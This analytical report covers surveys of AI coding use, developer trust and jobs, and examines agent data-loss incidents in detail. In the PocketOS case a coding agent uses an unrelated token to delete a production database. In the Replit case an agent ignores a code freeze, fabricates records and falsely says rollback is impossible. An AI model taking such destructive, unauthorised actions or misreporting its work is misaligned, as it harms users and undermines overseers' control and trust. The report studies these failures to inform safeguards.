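Commentators who compare Google's 75% with a survey figure most often use the 42% average for 2025 in Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Of the 1,149 respondents, 979 answered that question, all in October 2025, before the switch to agents that Karpathy described. Everyone in the sample had used AI at work in the past year, and including people who never used it would have lowered the average.

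The same respondents estimated that the share was 6% in 2023 and predicted that it would reach 65% in 2027. All these figures come from one survey, so the steep rise in Sonar's chart is based on what respondents remembered and predicted.

Newer surveys give higher shares but ask about other things:

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, October 2025 | 979 people who write code or manage those who do | their code that AI generated or significantly assisted | 42% on average |
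| State of Web Dev AI, 2026 | 7,258 web developers | their code that AI generated | 56% on average, up from about 28% |
| New Relic, published June 2026 | 200 American technology managers | their organization's weekly code that AI generated or significantly refactored | 51% to 75%, according to two-thirds of them |

*The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that the web developers' average doubled in a year, which fits the other evidence of a rapid shift. But people who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it, according to the survey's organizers, cited in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*. EconoTimes reports that New Relic's managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for software, and rightly warns against averaging such figures into an industry-wide share.

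InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. By contrast, respondents to METR's survey thought AI had made their work more valuable over much the same period.

Both groups may be right. If the shop's engineer spends the ten hours she saves on another feature, she works as long as before and may feel she has saved nothing, though the shop gets more from her week. The time may also have gone into checking, since engineering leaders told Atlassian that they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

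The earlier 68% may also have been too high. According to Atlassian, developers in 2025 spent only 16% of their time coding, or 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI had saved them ten hours of coding alone, they must have spent more than 16 hours a week on it before. That is possible, but half the developers also said they lost ten hours or more a week to other things, such as searching for information, which faster coding does little to reduce.

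### Trust and checking

Sonar's best-known finding is that 96% of developers "don't fully trust" AI-generated code to work correctly. That figure includes everyone who didn't completely agree that they trusted the code, even those who trust it somewhat. It would probably be high for code written by colleagues too. In a more useful direct comparison, 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 27% said it took less. Only 48% completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits commercially from these answers.

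Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey drew 30,903 responses. The company reported that 87% of those who answered its question about trust had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. But the answer choices had changed, so the two figures can't show how much trust rose. The 87% included the 48% who trusted AI only when they could easily verify its output and the 16% who trusted it only for low-risk work. Just under 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. The 2026 answers fit the way developers say they use agents, mostly under supervision and away from production.

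These respondents aren't a random sample either. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who now ask an AI their questions may have stopped visiting the site, so the survey may miss some of the heaviest AI users.

The latest large survey by DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA's *2025年AI辅助软件开发状况报告* (2025) reports that 90% used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, wrote in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes, but often reduces stability. Harvey told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement". A Google program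 has little reason to exaggerate the damage to stability, so this finding deserves some trust.

DORA followed up in 2026 with a report on the financial return from AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the report urges companies to invest in automated testing and to work in small batches, which would also shorten the shop's review queue. It builds on the 2025 research, so DORA has not yet published a large survey of how teams work with the agents of 2026.

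### Why most companies report no gain

*Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

The survey is weak evidence about Google or OpenAI because it covered the whole economy, including firms that write hardly any software. If programmers make up 2% of a retailer's costs and become 50% more productive, the retailer's overall productivity rises by only about 1%, which its executives may not notice. Nearly all of the three years it covered also came before December 2025. The survey is good evidence that AI had not yet transformed ordinary businesses, but a software company whose engineers use agents all day could have had a very different experience.

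The claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail has a much weaker basis. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT researchers, based on about 50 interviews, about 150 survey responses and a review of publicly announced projects. The report found that 20% of organizations had piloted an AI tool built for a particular business task and that 5% had put one into production. On those numbers, about a quarter of the pilots succeeded, and most of the organizations in the 95% never ran a pilot.

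### Skill and morale

404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* quotes developers who feel they are losing the ability to do their jobs. "It's making me dumber for sure," one said. A designer at a medium-sized technology company described orders to use agents for broad changes across the codebase, and said there was "no way to evaluate whether that much code is well-written or secure". *(Im)Paired Programming* found that agents harmed programmers' understanding of the code, which gives some support to the worry about skill.

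However, a developer can understand less of this month's code without becoming a worse programmer. To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same developers without AI before and after a year of heavy use. Such a loss would matter most for code review, because engineers have traditionally learned to judge code partly by writing it. Respondents to Sonar's survey most often named reviewing and validating AI-generated code as the most important skill for the future.

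Evidence on morale is mixed. In Sonar's survey, 54% of respondents who used AI said it had made them more satisfied with their jobs. Stack Overflow's survey asked about work in general and found 33% unhappy and 22% happy, with more unhappy than the year before. Those answers also reflect layoffs, pay and bad managers, and 62% of Stack Overflow's respondents viewed AI tools favorably, so AI is unlikely to explain all the unhappiness.

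At Google DeepMind, low morale seems to have had other causes too. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* drew on accounts from half a dozen current and former employees. Some blamed Google's contract with the Pentagon, and others blamed the feeling of being a step behind competitors. One said the company had not made agentic coding a priority while it was defending its search business. Google denied that poor morale was holding back its models and said fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier.

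### Jobs and layoffs

The clearest evidence of harm to developers' employment concerns beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held up. AI is a plausible cause, because companies tend to give beginners the small, clearly described tasks that AI does best.

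The timing makes AI a less convincing explanation for the whole decline. The decline began when AI tools could do little more than complete lines of code and answer questions, and when technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. But when the economists compared younger and older workers at the same companies, they found a similar gap across the occupations most exposed to AI, so a general slump at those companies can't fully explain the gap. Their data end before the agents of late 2025, which can do far more of a junior developer's work.

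Some developers may be going into business for themselves. In Stack Overflow's survey, the share working in one-person organizations rose from 4% to over 10% in a year. The company suggests that agents let one person do the work of a team, but also notes that people who can't find a job may be working for themselves instead, and the survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Several technology companies have linked job cuts to AI. 404 Media lists Meta, which said it would cut 10% of its workforce, and Snap, which said it would cut 16%. Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to 7% of its American employees. If a company cuts a fraction c of its staff and wants to produce as much as before, the productivity of those who remain has to rise by

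c / (1 − c)

For Meta this gain comes to about 11%, and for Snap about 19%. Those gains would have to hold across the whole staff, including sales and legal, but the 2026 studies measured only software development. Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests, while the Harvard researchers ruled out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks. Agents might therefore have made a cut of Meta's size possible among its engineers, but Snap's cut is larger than the Harvard results would support.

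Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, or because they expect it to improve. 404 Media notes that technology companies have boasted about how much they spend on AI tools instead of employees. A company that lays off engineers to buy computing power has cut jobs because of AI, even if its remaining engineers are no more productive than before.

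## The PocketOS data loss and the limits of human review

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent used one command to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Companies that hand more work to agents usually promise that people will catch the mistakes, but code review could not have caught this one. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing.

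### Nine seconds on April 24

The agent was Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's first trial had used, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers test changes before customers see them, when it found that a credential (a password or key) didn't match what the system expected. By Crane's account nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

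To do that, the agent needed an API token, a secret string that lets a program send Railway commands on a customer's behalf. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it in a `curl` command, which sends a web request from a terminal, to call `volumeDelete` with the ID of a volume. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane wrote that it took nine seconds.

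The volume held the production database, and the backups Crane could see disappeared with it. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment service was still billing businesses that had joined PocketOS during the missing three months, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

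### Where the accounts conflict

Railway recovered the data that weekend. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News, dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, April 26. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* shows the announcement with the date April 27, perhaps because of time zones. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane had complained of waiting more than 30 hours. Both can be true, because Cooper counted from their conversation and Crane from the deletion. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before the repair began.

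Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the data loss, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps in the data. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) describes that whole period as an outage.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". Neither account gives the time of the backup, so a few bookings from the last hours before the deletion could still be missing.

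The two companies also disagree about how Railway stores backups. Crane wrote that it keeps them in the same volume as the data, and Railway had warned in its documentation before the incident that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had spread to the ordinary backups and made them look unavailable. Crane was right about the backups he could see and restore himself. A recent copy did exist, contrary to his conclusion, but he could hardly have relied on it because only Railway's staff could reach it.

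Crane claimed that every Railway token has full power over a customer's account. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project and, optionally, to a single environment such as staging. PocketOS had the broadest kind. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab did not describe one that could change domains but not delete volumes. He also admitted that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

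Cursor's account of the incident is missing. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can block commands that might destroy production systems. It isn't clear whether PocketOS had switched them on, or whether they failed to flag a web request as dangerous.

### Why code review did not apply

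The agent's command was not part of a code change, so there was no pull request to review and no test run. It also would not have counted toward PocketOS's share of AI-written code. Even if two engineers had reviewed every line of AI-written code, PocketOS could still have lost the database.

Pichai's description of Google's AI-generated code as "approved by engineers" therefore addresses the risk that faulty code reaches customers. OpenAI's rule makes a human accountable for merged code. Neither statement covers which commands an agent may run on a live system. Google and OpenAI may strictly limit those commands, but these statements aren't evidence that they do.

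Crane took some responsibility. He told a critic, in a reply quoted by PC Gamer, that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer", and he stayed up for two days after the loss helping customers. Accountability can also make people more careful beforehand, but only about dangers they know of. Crane says he had no idea that a token made for domains could delete a disk.

Code review also gives people time to catch a faulty change before it is merged, and a team can usually roll it back afterward, whereas a direct command can take effect before anyone has read it. In *A World Model for Operations*, production engineer Beckett (2026) adds that machines can easily check code by compiling it and running tests, which made it possible to train models on enormous numbers of attempts. Live systems have no such easy check, and engineers often learn that something was wrong only from an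 incident. If Beckett is right, an agent's skill at writing code is a poor guide to how safely it can operate a database.

Teams can bring some actions back under review by turning them into proposals. Railway's dashboard lists changes to a customer's systems for review, and none takes effect until the customer deploys it. If the agent had used that list instead of bypassing the dashboard, Crane could have seen a database marked for removal. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a newer Railway service that has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and he writes that an agent there cannot "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent using the service could still find an old token in a file and send the same `curl` command.

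### The agent's decision

Much of the press coverage quoted the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated its rules. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an interview with Crane, warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened. A language model asked about an obvious disaster tends to produce a fitting apology, whatever the cause. The session log, which lists each command in order, is much better evidence.

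Rebholz's *Blameless Postmortem* states that staging and production shared a volume ID and quotes the agent's confession as evidence, but the agent wrote only that it hadn't checked whether they did. The loss can be explained without a shared ID, since an account-wide token would have worked on any of the company's volumes.

Crane had given the agent written rules, but the longest one in the confession forbids destructive git commands, which act on the history of a codebase. It doesn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting company, which is clearly worse. Even a rule that covered this would have been an instruction to a model, which makes a command less likely but can't block it. Crane likewise wrote that the limits have to be in the systems that carry out the agent's requests.

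The usual safeguard is a setting that stops the agent until a person approves a command, but approvals can take a lot of time. If the agents at the online shop run 300 commands a day and the engineer takes 20 seconds to review each, approvals take 100 minutes a day. If she reviews only irreversible commands on live systems, and there are three a day, they take one minute. This limit is also safer, because someone who approves 300 commands a day will soon stop reading them. Rebholz doubts that people read such requests at all.

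ServiceNow argues that the systems around the model failed, not the model itself. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which understates the model's responsibility. An employee who found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a disk without asking would get much of the blame, no matter how badly the company had stored the key.

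### The credential and the live system

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, because Railway would have rejected the request to delete a production volume. Keeping the powerful token in a secrets manager, which stores keys and releases them only to approved programs, would also have prevented it.

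Creating a narrow token takes a few minutes. The larger drawback is the delay when the agent reaches something it isn't allowed to do. With a staging token, PocketOS's agent might have stopped at the credential mismatch and waited for Crane. An agent that stops at midnight does nothing until someone arrives in the morning, so least privilege reduces the overnight work that makes agents attractive.

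PocketOS had separate test and live systems, but the separation failed because the agent working on the test system could read a key to both. A safer setup would use a different account for each system and run the agent on a machine with no keys to the live one. Engineers would then have to maintain both systems, and faults that appear only with real customers' data would take longer to reproduce.

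Three months later, another developer lost data in a similar way. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed the live database. Backups saved only part of the data. Opus 5 was newer than the model PocketOS used, so using the latest model was not enough to protect a developer who had given it unlimited rights.

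### The missing confirmation

Railway had already announced in August 2025 that customers could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours (Railway, 2025). This applied to volumes that people deleted through the dashboard. The API, which programs use, still deleted volumes immediately.

Abdelwahab explained that automated deployment systems rely on the API to carry out any authenticated request. Crane wants the API to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as a reply to a text message. That would probably have saved his database, since nobody at PocketOS wanted to delete it. But it would also delay a harmless script that removes old test volumes at three in the morning.

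Railway instead chose to wait 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through the API, too, a change it made the week after the incident (Railway, 2026). Scripts can carry on without waiting for anyone, and customers have two days to notice a mistake. Had this delay been in place on April 24, the database would presumably still have gone offline, but Crane could have restored it himself without waiting for Railway's chief executive.

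Delaying deletion can cause minor problems. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, saw that a deleted volume was still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept rerunning the command. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the system's reply should make clear that the deletion is scheduled.

### Backups in the same place as the data

Before the incident, the customer tlonny had asked about almost exactly this danger on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The customer often wiped test volumes and worried about accidentally wiping the live one and losing the backups too.

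An independent backup is one that the same credential can't delete. It would not have prevented the outage at PocketOS, but it would have made the loss much smaller. A company that copies its database once a day loses at most 24 hours of data in an accident, and 12 on average, whereas Crane's customers were missing three months of data on Saturday. Railway's later guide to database backups recommends that customers also export the contents to a file they fully control. As of August 2026, it still warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups.

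This safeguard hardly slows engineers down, because the copying is automatic. It does require storage, and someone has to practice restoring the data occasionally, since an untested backup may be incomplete. For a small company, it is probably the best value of these measures. It protects against careless people, broken disks and attackers as well as agents, and it doesn't depend on predicting which command an agent will run.

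### Replit, Meta and Amazon

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose product builds software from plain-language requests, deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin. Vanlightly's *Remediation* says that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* adds that he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, and that the agent invented 4,000 user records to fill the gap. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible.

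Lemkin's case is the clearer example of an agent acting against an instruction, because his order covered every kind of change, while the rule quoted at PocketOS was about something else. In both cases people were at first led to believe that the data was permanently lost. When an agent reports that damage is permanent, or a dashboard shows no backups, there is reason to call the hosting company before rebuilding anything by hand.

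Large companies have had accidents too. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data without any outside attacker, and SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted two hours. Backups and delayed deletion don't help once people have seen the data. Only limits on what the agent can read or publish would prevent such an exposure. Both articles mention the incident briefly and don't trace the agent's permissions step by step, so they are less useful to engineers who want to avoid a repeat than the accounts by Crane and Railway, which do.

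Amazon gave its own account of its retail site's outages in March 2026 and denied that AI-written code was the root cause. A large company can investigate an accident better than a founder working alone through a weekend, but it also has more reason to publish only its conclusion.

### What case reports can show

PocketOS's data loss proves that an agent assigned to a test system can destroy a live one, and the published details show how. Railway changed its API within days in response. One well-documented case can justify such a fix, regardless of how common these accidents are.

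The PocketOS loss can't show how often such accidents happen. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists it as incident 1469, but how many failures the database lists depends on press attention as well as on how many occur. Deletions that a company quietly repairs never reach it. Sutter, in *Poll*, writes that he regularly hears of agents deleting production data or acting when told not to, and asked his readers what they had seen. People who have seen such failures are the most likely to answer. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a single accident, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

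Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many sessions agents worked with access to live data. Fifty publicly known deletions in a year would be one per thousand sessions if there were 50,000 such sessions, but one per million if there were 50 million. Surveys don't provide that number either. Crane, for example, could truthfully have told Stack Overflow that he didn't use AI on production systems, because he had given his agent a task in staging.

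These cases also don't show that people are more careful than agents. In *Production Data Loss*, posted on Railway's forum two weeks after the PocketOS incident, muckenhammer-create reported accidentally replacing a live database volume and losing all the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent. Agents might make fewer such mistakes per task than tired engineers and still cause more damage in total, because they carry out many more tasks and run commands too fast for anyone to intervene.

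Railway's 48-hour delay could help settle the comparison. When a customer restores a volume within that time, the deletion was probably a mistake, so Railway could measure what share of deletions customers undo. It would first have to record whether a person or an agent sent each request. In April, its API handled the agent's command like any other.
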